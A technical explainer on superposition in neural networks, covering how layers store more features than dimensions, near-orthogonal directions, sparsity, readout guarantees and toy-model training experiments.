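# Superposition in neural networks: how activations hold more features than dimensions

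## What it means to store more features than dimensions

Superposition means that a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network stores each feature along its own direction in the layer's space of possible outputs. When there are more directions than dimensions, some of them have to overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. If only a few features are active on any one input, those traces are usually small enough to tolerate.

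Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes from its internal numbers. Single neurons are the obvious place to start, but in language models they rarely correspond to a single clear concept. Superposition would explain why. It would also explain how a network can seem to represent millions of distinct concepts when a layer has only thousands of dimensions, a puzzle that Levine (2026) poses to mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*.

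### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A network processes its input in layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer then produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. An activation vector with n numbers is a point in a space with n dimensions.

A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately. One such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one entry of the result.

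Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also have a residual stream, a running activation vector that each layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The neurons that read from and write to the stream far outnumber these dimensions. They sit in the MLP layers, while attention layers move information between tokens. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it.

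The axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. If you rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. The axes of an MLP layer do matter, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which can favour features that line up with single coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the starting point for most later work on the subject, reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates with this special status.

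### Features as directions

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function from texts to numbers, such as whether the text is a question, whether it is about dogs, or whether a number should come next. Under this definition, features are properties of the text and exist independently of any model.

Defining a feature as any function of the input is simple but very permissive. "Cat" and "car" look like two features and "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them, but the definition counts all three. Elhage and colleagues raise this objection. They also object to counting only the properties that people understand, since AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might represent some chemical structure that nobody yet recognises. They settle provisionally on properties to which a sufficiently large network would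 reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. The lack of a precise definition matters because any claim about "more features than dimensions" requires a way of counting features. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

Call the value of feature i on a given input $f_i$, and the vector along which the network writes that feature $w_i$, its feature direction. With N features in all, the activation vector $h$ is

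$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_N w_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i w_i$$

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, "is in French" with direction (1, 0) and "is a question" with direction (0, 1). A French statement gives the activation vector (1, 0), and a French question gives (1, 1).

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way, with features as directions in activation space and activations as weighted sums of those directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally, but with approximate equality instead of the exact equality in the formula above. The definition is also relative to a list of properties, so the same layer may be linear for one list and not for another. The hypothesis doesn't imply that features are easy to compute. Recognising French from a string of tokens is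 thoroughly nonlinear, and only the final step, from feature values to activation vector, is a weighted sum.

Elhage and colleagues give efficiency as a reason to expect linear storage to be common. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, whereas a feature stored in some curved fashion would take several layers to extract. They present this argument as an intuition, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of storage.

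Garg and colleagues add a useful distinction. Linear representation is the claim that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that one dot product returns each feature's value to within a small error. Earlier work often ran the two together, but a layer can store features linearly when no linear readout gets them all back. (A readout is any procedure that estimates feature values from an activation vector.)

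### Why the directions must overlap

Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, which is to say that their dot product $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$ is zero. Orthogonality makes reading trivial. Give every feature direction a length of 1 and take the dot product of the activation vector with $w_i$:

$$\langle w_i, h \rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$$

If all the directions are orthogonal, the sum on the right is zero and reading feature i gives exactly $f_i$. If some overlap, the sum is the interference, which is the error in reading feature i that comes from other active features.

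A space with n dimensions holds at most n mutually orthogonal directions. On a sheet of paper, for example, two lines can cross at a right angle, but no third line through the same point can be perpendicular to both. The limit holds because orthogonal directions are linearly independent, and n dimensions hold at most n independent directions. They are independent because any weighted sum of the other directions has a dot product of zero with $w_i$, while $w_i$ has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the sum can't equal $w_i$. When N is greater than n, at least one pair of features must therefore overlap, meaning that their directions have a nonzero dot product.

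Levine illustrates the resulting error with five directions in a plane, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the dot product with feature 1's direction, $w_1$, is 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. The dot products for the three inactive features are −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5. A ReLU sets these to zero, so the only remaining error is that the two active features are overestimated.

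If features 1 and 3 are switched on instead, with feature 2 between them, their directions add up to 0.62 times $w_2$. No readout can distinguish this from feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62. How well the pentagon stores five features therefore depends on how often such pairs occur together.

### Overlap and recovery

Overlap alone is no achievement, since five random arrows in a plane overlap too. The definition from Prieto and colleagues therefore asks two things of a set of features before it counts as being in superposition:

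1. Every feature in the set has a direction with a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

They measure recovery with the familiar $R^2$ of statistics. If $\hat{f}_i$ is the readout's estimate, then

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

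A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the average. The expectation is over the inputs that occur, so a readout can fail completely on a rare combination of features and still pass.

Neither condition involves n. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set of features no larger than the number of dimensions can satisfy both. The case of interest is N greater than n, where at least one pair of features must overlap, but this alone does not determine whether any readout works.

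### Why polysemantic neurons are not proof

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties, and a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. A layer with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature, so superposition predicts polysemantic neurons. However, Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show that not every polysemantic neuron is a sign of superposition.

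In the earlier layer with two neurons and two features, "is in French" has the direction (1, 0) and "is a question" has (0, 1), so each neuron is monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives "is in French" the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "is a question" the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron now goes up for French texts and down for questions, and the second goes up for both. Anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic.

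But the two directions are still at right angles, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction returns that feature's value exactly, without interference. There are only as many features as dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while the angles between feature directions stay the same under any rotation. Evidence for superposition has to concern those angles, which are much harder to measure in a trained network than the responses of neurons.

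### Sparsity

Features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs, so the number k of features active at once is much smaller than the total number N. A recipe for onion soup, for example, concerns food, gives instructions and may be in French, but it has nothing to do with chess openings, maritime law, Python code or most other subjects. Elhage and colleagues make the same point by noting that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

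The smallest possible case shows how much sparsity helps. Shi and colleagues store two features in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The readout takes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ as the value of the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ as the value of the second. Both values are correct unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both readouts are 0. This happens with probability $p^2$, and $R^2$ for each feature is $1 - p/(1-p)$. That is 0.57 for features active on 30% of inputs and 0.99 for features active on 1%.

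The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of the same number never gets above an $R^2$ of 0.5, no matter how rare the features are.

Features in real text are not independent, although this calculation assumes they are. "December" and "Christmas", for example, appear together far more often than they would by chance, so $p^2$ can badly underestimate how often a given pair collides. But interference isn't always harmful. If "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, some leakage from the "December" feature pushes the estimate of "Christmas" in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues found small networks that exploit this effect.

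### Where the idea came from

The problem of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a shorter one is older than language models. Shi and colleagues connect superposition to compressed sensing in mathematics and to sparse coding, a neuroscience idea associated with Olshausen and Field (1996) in which a few active elements from a large set describe an image. Word vectors drew attention to linear structure in learned representations. Mikolov and colleagues (2013) found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to "queen", and Garg and colleagues place Arora and colleagues (2018) in the same line of work. In image networks, Alain and Bengio (2016) showed that linear classifiers could extract properties such as the presence of a dog more and more easily from deeper layers, while other researchers catalogued neurons and found some that detected curves and others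 that responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Several interpretability papers had already speculated about superposition before 2022, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues used the word for the crowding of the residual stream. They knew of no unambiguous demonstration that features share dimensions in this way, so in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) Elhage and colleagues set out to provide one in small networks whose features they had chosen.

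### Four questions for the evidence

Researchers can inspect the feature directions directly in a small network of that sort. A trained language model comes with no list of its features or their directions, so researchers have to infer them from the activation vectors they record while running text through the model. Shi and colleagues grade the resulting claims on a six-level scale, and four questions cover the distinctions that matter most here. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". The next word should be "are", not "is", so a plausible feature is "the subject is plural".

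1. Is the feature present? It is if some readout, of whatever kind, predicts from the activation vector whether the subject is plural, and does so better than a guess made without the vector.
2. Can it be read? Here the value has to come back within a stated tolerance, from a stated kind of readout. A low score for a linear readout does not show that the feature is missing, as the two features in one dimension make plain.
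3. Which direction is it? A readout that detects plurals perfectly need not point along the feature direction $w_i$. It only has to respond to plurals and stay orthogonal, or nearly so, to the directions of the *other* features. Garg and colleagues prove that a good readout vector and the feature direction can themselves be almost at right angles.
4. Does the model use it? A readout may track something that merely goes along with plural subjects. To find out, researchers have to intervene: overwrite the relevant part of the activation vector with the value it takes for "The key on the table", and see whether "is" becomes more likely relative to "are".

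## The mathematics of nearly orthogonal directions

An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other. If the angles can be a few degrees off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n, and a readout can tolerate the small errors this causes. But whether a readout can recover the features stored along those directions depends on how many features are active, which ones are active, and what kind of readout it is.

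### Random directions

If we pick two directions of length 1 at random in n dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first is (1, 0, ..., 0). Their dot product, or overlap, is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. The typical overlap (strictly, the root mean square) is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are typically within a degree of a right angle.

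Overlaps much larger than this are extremely rare. To show it, Garg and colleagues build each direction by coin flips, so that every coordinate is either $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$. The dot product of two such directions is an average of n random signs, which mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, then limits the chance of an overlap larger than μ:

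$$P\big(|\langle w_i, w_j \rangle| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$$

N directions form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair at all exceeds μ is at most $N^2 e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. If that number is below 1, at least one set of coin flips must keep every pair within the tolerance. This works for any N up to

$$N = e^{n\mu^2/4}$$

so at a fixed tolerance, doubling n squares the number of directions. In 4,096 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.2, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions.

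With a tolerance of 0.05, the same formula gives only 13 directions, far fewer than the 4,096 that fit with no overlap at all. The formula gives more than $n$ directions only when the tolerance is several times $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Levine gets the same growth from a lemma that Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. They showed that a linear map can send any N points into a number of dimensions proportional to log N while barely changing the distances between them. Applying such a map to the origin and the tips of N perpendicular vectors gives N nearly perpendicular vectors in far fewer dimensions. No construction can do much better, because a theorem of Alon (2003), which Garg and colleagues also use, limits the exponent to nμ² times a factor of order log(1/μ).

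### How far careful design can reduce overlap

Carefully arranging the directions barely reduces their average overlap compared with choosing them at random.

Shi and colleagues give the argument. Put all the dot products $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$ into an N-by-N table. Each direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to N. The eigenvalues of the table, which measure how strongly it stretches space along its own axes, also add up to N. But the directions live in n dimensions, so at most n eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all n are equal to N/n, which makes it at least N²/n. This is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Take away the N ones on the diagonal and what remains is the total overlap:

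$$\sum_{i \ne j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N(N-n)}{n}$$

Dividing by the N(N−1) off-diagonal entries gives a floor on the average squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of that average, which gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

Arrangements that reach the first bound are called tight frames. Those that reach the second are called equiangular tight frames, and every pair of directions in them overlaps by the same amount. Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have a total overlap of exactly 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, so they form a tight frame. But their largest overlap is 0.81 in absolute value, above the Welch bound of 0.61. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach both bounds.

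For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible total overlap is about 2.43 × 10⁸, and random directions average 2.44 × 10⁸. Choosing the directions carefully can therefore reduce the total by less than half a percent. Careful choice has more room to reduce the largest overlap. The coin-flip bound above puts the largest of the 500 billion overlaps below about 0.12 with 90% probability, whereas the Welch floor is 0.016.

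### Signal and interference

A readout vector $v_i$ need not be the feature direction $w_i$. Applied to an activation vector h, it returns

$$\langle v_i, h \rangle = \underbrace{\langle v_i, w_i \rangle f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \ne i} \langle v_i, w_j \rangle f_j}_{\text{interference}}$$

The interference depends on how readout vectors overlap with feature directions, not on how the feature directions overlap with each other. Garg and colleagues use this to construct readout vectors almost at right angles to their own features' directions. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors, add one long vector a to every feature direction, and add another long vector b, nearly orthogonal to a, to every readout vector. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, as do all the readout vectors, but every readout still works because a and b barely overlap. This construction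 requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout vector must nearly coincide with its feature direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

Choosing the readout vectors separately from the feature directions can also lower the average error. For uncorrelated features that all have variance σ², Shi and colleagues show that reading each feature along its own direction leaves a total squared error of at least σ²N(N−n)/n. The best separate readout can reduce this to σ²(N−n), up to 244 times less for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

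The remaining error is still large, because the features have a total variance of σ²N and the best linear readout explains, on average, at most n/N of it. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.4%, however sparse the features are. But this measure understates how well the scheme can work. A rare feature has very little variance to explain, while interference adds a small error on almost every input, including all the inputs where the feature is off. A threshold can remove most of that error.

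### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a layer stores a million features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of them are active with value 1. The activation vector is a sum of 100 nearly perpendicular unit vectors, so by Pythagoras its length is about 10. The direction of an inactive feature is random relative to this vector, so its reading is typically about $10 \times 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.16. In general, with $k$ features active at value 1 in $n$ dimensions, the noise is about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

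Suppose the readout marks a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5. That threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 0.07% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point. With 999,900 inactive features, this gives roughly 700 false alarms. The readout therefore marks about 800 features as active, nearly always including all 100 that are.

With fewer active features the problem disappears quickly:

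| Active features | Typical noise | Inactive features above 0.5 | Active features below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | less than one in a million inputs | less than one in a million inputs |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 | 2.3 |

These are average numbers per input, except in the first row, which shows how rare even a single error is. Errors rise steeply because the tail of the bell curve falls off quickly. Going from 20 active features to 100 only roughly doubles the noise, but that moves the threshold from seven standard deviations to three.

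With 100 active features, a threshold of 0.7 works better, giving only about four false alarms and three misses. But this assumes every active feature has a value of 1. A feature active at 0.5 would nearly always be missed.

The threshold also resolves the puzzle about explained variance. With 20 active features, subtracting 0.5 from each reading, applying a ReLU and doubling the result gives exactly zero for inactive features and 1, with an error of about 0.14, for active ones. This explains about 98% of the variance, whereas no linear readout of the same vectors can explain more than 0.4% on average.

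The calculations above assume that interference follows a normal distribution. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) tested a similar approximation with 40,000 random trials for each setting, using between 2 and 24 active features, up to 4,096 features in total and up to 512 dimensions. As failures became rare, the predicted failure rate came close to the observed one. The trials couldn't test failure rates below about 0.25%, so applying the approximation to a million features with almost no errors is still an extrapolation.

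Vompa also proves a guarantee that needs no bell curve. Fix a set of k active features with values between −1 and 1, and choose the feature directions at random. Without any other noise, a linear readout gets every value right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this covers up to 30 active features in the example. The required number of dimensions grows in proportion to k but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

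### Why some inputs are much worse

The calculation assumed that the active features were unrelated to the feature being read. With the same million directions, an inactive feature can be misread if the 20 features whose directions overlap with it most are all active. Their overlaps average about 0.068, so together they produce a reading of roughly 1.36. This makes the inactive feature look more active than a feature that is on, even though 20 active features normally cause no trouble.

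Overlaps with random signs partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt{k}$. If the overlaps are instead chosen to have the same sign, none of them cancel and the sum grows like $k$. To hold the error fixed, $n$ must grow with the square of the sum, so it grows in proportion to $k$ in the first case and $k^2$ in the second.

A guarantee that covers every possible input has to allow for the second case. The simplest one keeps every overlap below ε/k, so that no k features can add up to an error of more than ε. Putting this tolerance into the formula for random directions gives

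$$n \approx \frac{4k^2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln N$$

For a million features, ε = 0.5 and 20 active features, this argument requires about 88,000 dimensions. With 100 active features it requires 2.2 million, which is more than one dimension per feature, so superposition would provide no benefit. In 4,096 dimensions, the argument works for at most four active features.

Perhaps a better choice of directions and readout vectors could avoid the k²? Garg and colleagues prove that it can't, apart from logarithmic factors. If one linear map must read every feature to within ε on every input with up to k active features, n must be at least of order

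$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log\frac{N}{k}$$

The result requires N to be larger than about 5k³/ε². With ε = 0.5, it applies to a million features if k = 20, but not if k = 100.

The proof first shows that each feature's readout vector can overlap by more than ε/k with fewer than 2k other features. If there were 2k such overlaps, at least k of them would share a sign, and switching on those k features would push the reading off by more than the allowed ε.

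The next step uses the table of dot products between all the readout vectors and all the feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most n because the vectors have n dimensions. Alon's theorem shows that a table with low rank can't have ones on the diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else. The same holds for the part of the table that belongs to any large enough group of features, so every such group contains at least one sizeable overlap between a readout vector and another feature's direction. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then gives a minimum number of sizeable overlaps in the whole table. If n is too small, at least one readout vector has 2k of them, which is a contradiction.

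Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to the task of deciding whether each feature is on or off, and conclude that a bias and an activation function such as ReLU don't substantially raise the number of features a layer can store. This is consistent with the threshold's success with 20 active features, because that calculation allowed rare failures and theirs allows none.

Vompa says the guarantee that grows with k is the relevant one for real networks, because they typically operate on one input at a time and don't need to handle every conceivable combination of features. That seems right, but the guarantee also requires the set of active features to be unrelated to their directions. If a network gives related features similar directions, the harmful combinations may be common, though some of the leakage may help, as with "December" and "Christmas".

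### Two features in one dimension, three in two

Two features in one dimension, $h = f_1 - f_2$, illustrate what the nonlinearity contributes. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are active, while the best linear readout explains just half the variance of each feature. The linear readout is limited because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent and contribute equally to the variance of $h$. If each feature is 1 with probability $p$, the best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$.

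For p = 0.01, this estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, so it is off by about a half in both cases. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the variance shrinks along with the error.

Shi and colleagues also compare sharing with storing the first feature exactly and always reporting the second as 0. The total squared error is p for this alternative and 2p² for sharing with a ReLU readout. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and for p = 0.01 its error is 50 times smaller.

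Three features fit into two dimensions if their unit directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with positive value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right pair remains after the ReLU but at half the correct values. If all three are active with value 1, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

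*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such collisions by assigning the three directions to red, green and blue. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation vector as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). If every colour may use at most two of red, green and blue, the salmon pink is excluded and each activation vector corresponds to only one colour.

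That restriction helps some readouts more than others. For a strong red with a little green, (1, 0.2, 0), the three dot products are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, so a ReLU keeps the red and loses the green. The nonnegative amounts that produce the same activation vector all have the form (1 + c, 0.2 + c, c), where c is zero or more. Their total is smallest when c = 0, so choosing the smallest total recovers both colours exactly. This works because it considers the three values together, whereas the ReLU treats each one separately.

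### Readouts that search for a sparse answer

Compressed sensing applies this idea on a large scale. It suggests that the 700 false alarms in the example come from the readout, not from having too few dimensions. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and 4,096 dimensions would provide 4,096 bits even at one bit each. Random directions also avoid the exact collisions that occur in the plane. With probability 1, any 4,096 of them are linearly independent, so two different inputs with at most 2,048 active features each can't produce the same activation vector.

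If information were the only concern, a layer could store a list of the active features and their values, which takes about 2k numbers. Vompa explains that this would be fragile because a slight error in a feature's position on the list could replace it with an unrelated feature. When features are directions, a slight error in the activation vector changes the readings only slightly.

To recover the features, one could search for the smallest set of active features that reproduces the activation vector exactly, but the number of possible sets is astronomical. Compressed sensing replaces this search with an easier one. Of all the lists of values that reproduce h, it chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute values:

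$$\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |f_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i w_i = h$$

This is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, and computers can solve it efficiently.

The easier search doesn't always find the right answer, but Levine states a condition under which it does, called restricted isometry. The map from feature values to activation vectors must roughly preserve the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero values, changing the squared length by a fraction δ of less than $1/\sqrt{2}$.

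The condition uses 2k because two lists with k active features each can differ in up to 2k places. If the map never shrinks such a difference to zero, the two lists can't share an activation vector. The condition also requires the difference to keep most of its length, which is enough for the convex search to return the exact values on every input with at most k active features.

Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once n is larger than some constant times

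$$k \log\frac{N}{k}$$

Garg and colleagues trace this result to Candès and colleagues (2006) and to Donoho (2006). For a million features, it gives about 920 dimensions with 100 active and about 220 with 20 active, before multiplying by the constant. So a nonlinear readout can cover every input with a number of dimensions proportional to k.

The drawback is that the search needs more computation than a single neuron can do. It has to solve a new problem for each activation vector, usually by repeated correction, while a neuron computes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function. A network with many layers could carry out several rounds of correction. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can implement algorithms of this kind. Such readouts are therefore possible inside a language model, but the proof isn't evidence that trained models use them.

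### What one ReLU layer can guarantee

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a readout that takes less computation and needs only a single layer. Their features are either 0 or 1. The layer takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, adds a separate bias to each and applies a ReLU. Recovery succeeds if the outputs are positive for exactly the active features. This requires less than getting the values right, though they also bound the error in the values for random inputs.

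First, they let each feature be active independently with probability p. Their bias subtracts half the squared length of the feature direction, along with the average interference. For directions of length 1, recovery then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$p \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2N/\delta)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right)$$

where μ is the largest overlap and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of dot products. For a tight frame λ is N/n. If the largest overlap is also much smaller than 1/log N, the layer can handle an average number of active features of order n/log N.

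The theorem gives no guarantee for the million random directions with δ = 0.1, because it requires the largest overlap to be below about 0.045 and theirs is more than twice that. The readout still works with 20 active features, according to the earlier arithmetic. The theorem is stricter because its proof uses a bound based on the largest overlap, even though very few pairs come close to it. If a tight frame kept every overlap to about 0.016, the theorem would cover an average of about 20 active features.

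Their second set of results covers every input with at most k active features. An inactive feature's highest possible reading is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. An active feature's lowest possible reading is its own squared length minus the total size of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, the highest inactive reading is smaller than the lowest active reading. This is easy to check for any given set of directions, unlike the corresponding condition in compressed sensing.

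For example, an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions has overlaps of +1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an inactive feature has a readout of at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. Beyond three active features, however, thresholding fails only for particular combinations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features that a threshold of 6/7 recovers perfectly.

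For equiangular tight frames with more than n + 1 directions, the largest k that works on every input is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{2} \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{n(N-1)}{N-n}} \right\rceil \right\rfloor$$

which is about $\sqrt{n}/2$ when N is much larger than n. For random directions they prove that recovery works up to k of order $\sqrt{n/\log N}$, and that it fails beyond order $\sqrt{n}$.

The table puts the results side by side, leaving out constants and the dependence on the permitted error:

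| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input with k active features | k² log N is enough, and nearly k² is necessary | Garg and colleagues |
| One linear map, random directions | A set of k features unrelated to the directions, with rare failures | k log N is enough | Vompa |
| ReLU with a bias, features 0 or 1 | Random inputs with k active on average, with rare failures | k log N is enough for tight frames with small overlaps | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
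| ReLU with a bias, features 0 or 1 | Every input with k active features | k² for equiangular tight frames; k² log N is enough for random directions | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with k active features, exact values | k log(N/k) is enough for random directions | Candès and colleagues |

All of these results concern directions chosen at random or by design. They prove that a readout works for these directions, but not that training produces them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, and it may drop some features, give others their own dimension, or place features that occur together close to each other. Any of these would change the numbers in the worked example, for better or worse. The readouts also assume that the feature directions are known, which they aren't in a trained language model.

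## Experiments on small networks trained to compress features

To test whether training produces overlapping directions, Elhage and colleagues trained networks solely to compress a long list of feature values into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They generated the features themselves, so they knew what each network had to store and could read every feature's direction from the network's weights.

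### The model and its data

The input is a list $f$ of N feature values. The network compresses it into an activation vector of n numbers, with n smaller than N, and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction $w_i$, so $Wf$ is the usual weighted sum of directions. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of h with each direction, and b adds a learned constant, the bias, to each result. For a single feature, this gives

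$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $\|w_i\|$ is the length of the direction. Lengths no longer have to be 1. Training can shrink a direction to nothing, in which case the network has dropped that feature and its output is the same for every input. The best constant output is the feature's average value, which the bias can supply.

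These networks use the same matrix to write and read features, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. However, they can't lower their error by choosing readout vectors separately from the feature directions.

In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. At 90% sparsity (S = 0.9), each feature is active on a fraction p = 1 − S = 10% of inputs. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much an error in that feature adds to the loss:

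$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i (f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2\Big]$$

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network do its task. A detector for floppy ears, for example, is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds.

### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest demonstration uses five features of different importance and two dimensions. What the network learns depends on the sparsity:

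- At 0% sparsity, the two most important features get perpendicular directions and the network drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the four most important features form two opposite pairs, with the pairs at right angles to each other. The network drops only the least important feature.
- At 90% sparsity, all five features are stored, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

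Elhage and colleagues saw much the same progression with 20 features in five dimensions and with 80 features in 20. Overlap appeared first among the less important features and reached the most important ones only at high sparsity. A version they trained without the ReLU always stored only the n most important features, however sparse the data.

### What the loss rewards

The version without the ReLU is the easier one to explain. Adapting a result of Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write its loss, up to scale, as

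$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \langle w_j, w_i \rangle^2$$

The first term, feature benefit, falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second term measures interference between features.

Suppose all five features have importance 1. Storing two and dropping three gives a loss of 3, all from the dropped features. Arranging all five as a pentagon of unit directions gives a loss of 7.5, all from interference. Shrinking the pentagon until each direction has a squared length of 2/5 reduces the loss to 3, with 1.8 from the shrinking and 1.2 from interference. This equals the loss from dropping three features, and no arrangement does better. If the features differ in importance, storing only the two most important gives the lowest loss. The loss formula doesn't include sparsity.

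With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. Let $L_k$ be the total loss from inputs with exactly k active features, before weighting by how often such inputs occur. Then

$$L = S^N L_0 + p\,S^{N-1} L_1 + p^2 S^{N-2} L_2 + \dots$$

When p is small enough, the first two terms dominate. $L_0$ is the loss on an input with no active features, where the only possible error comes from positive biases. If active features have value 1, then $L_1$ is

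$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_j, w_i \rangle + b_j\big)^2$$

The two terms mean the same as before, but negative interference now adds no error because the ReLU sets it to zero. Two features in opposite directions therefore cause no error unless both are active. A negative bias can also cancel small amounts of positive interference.

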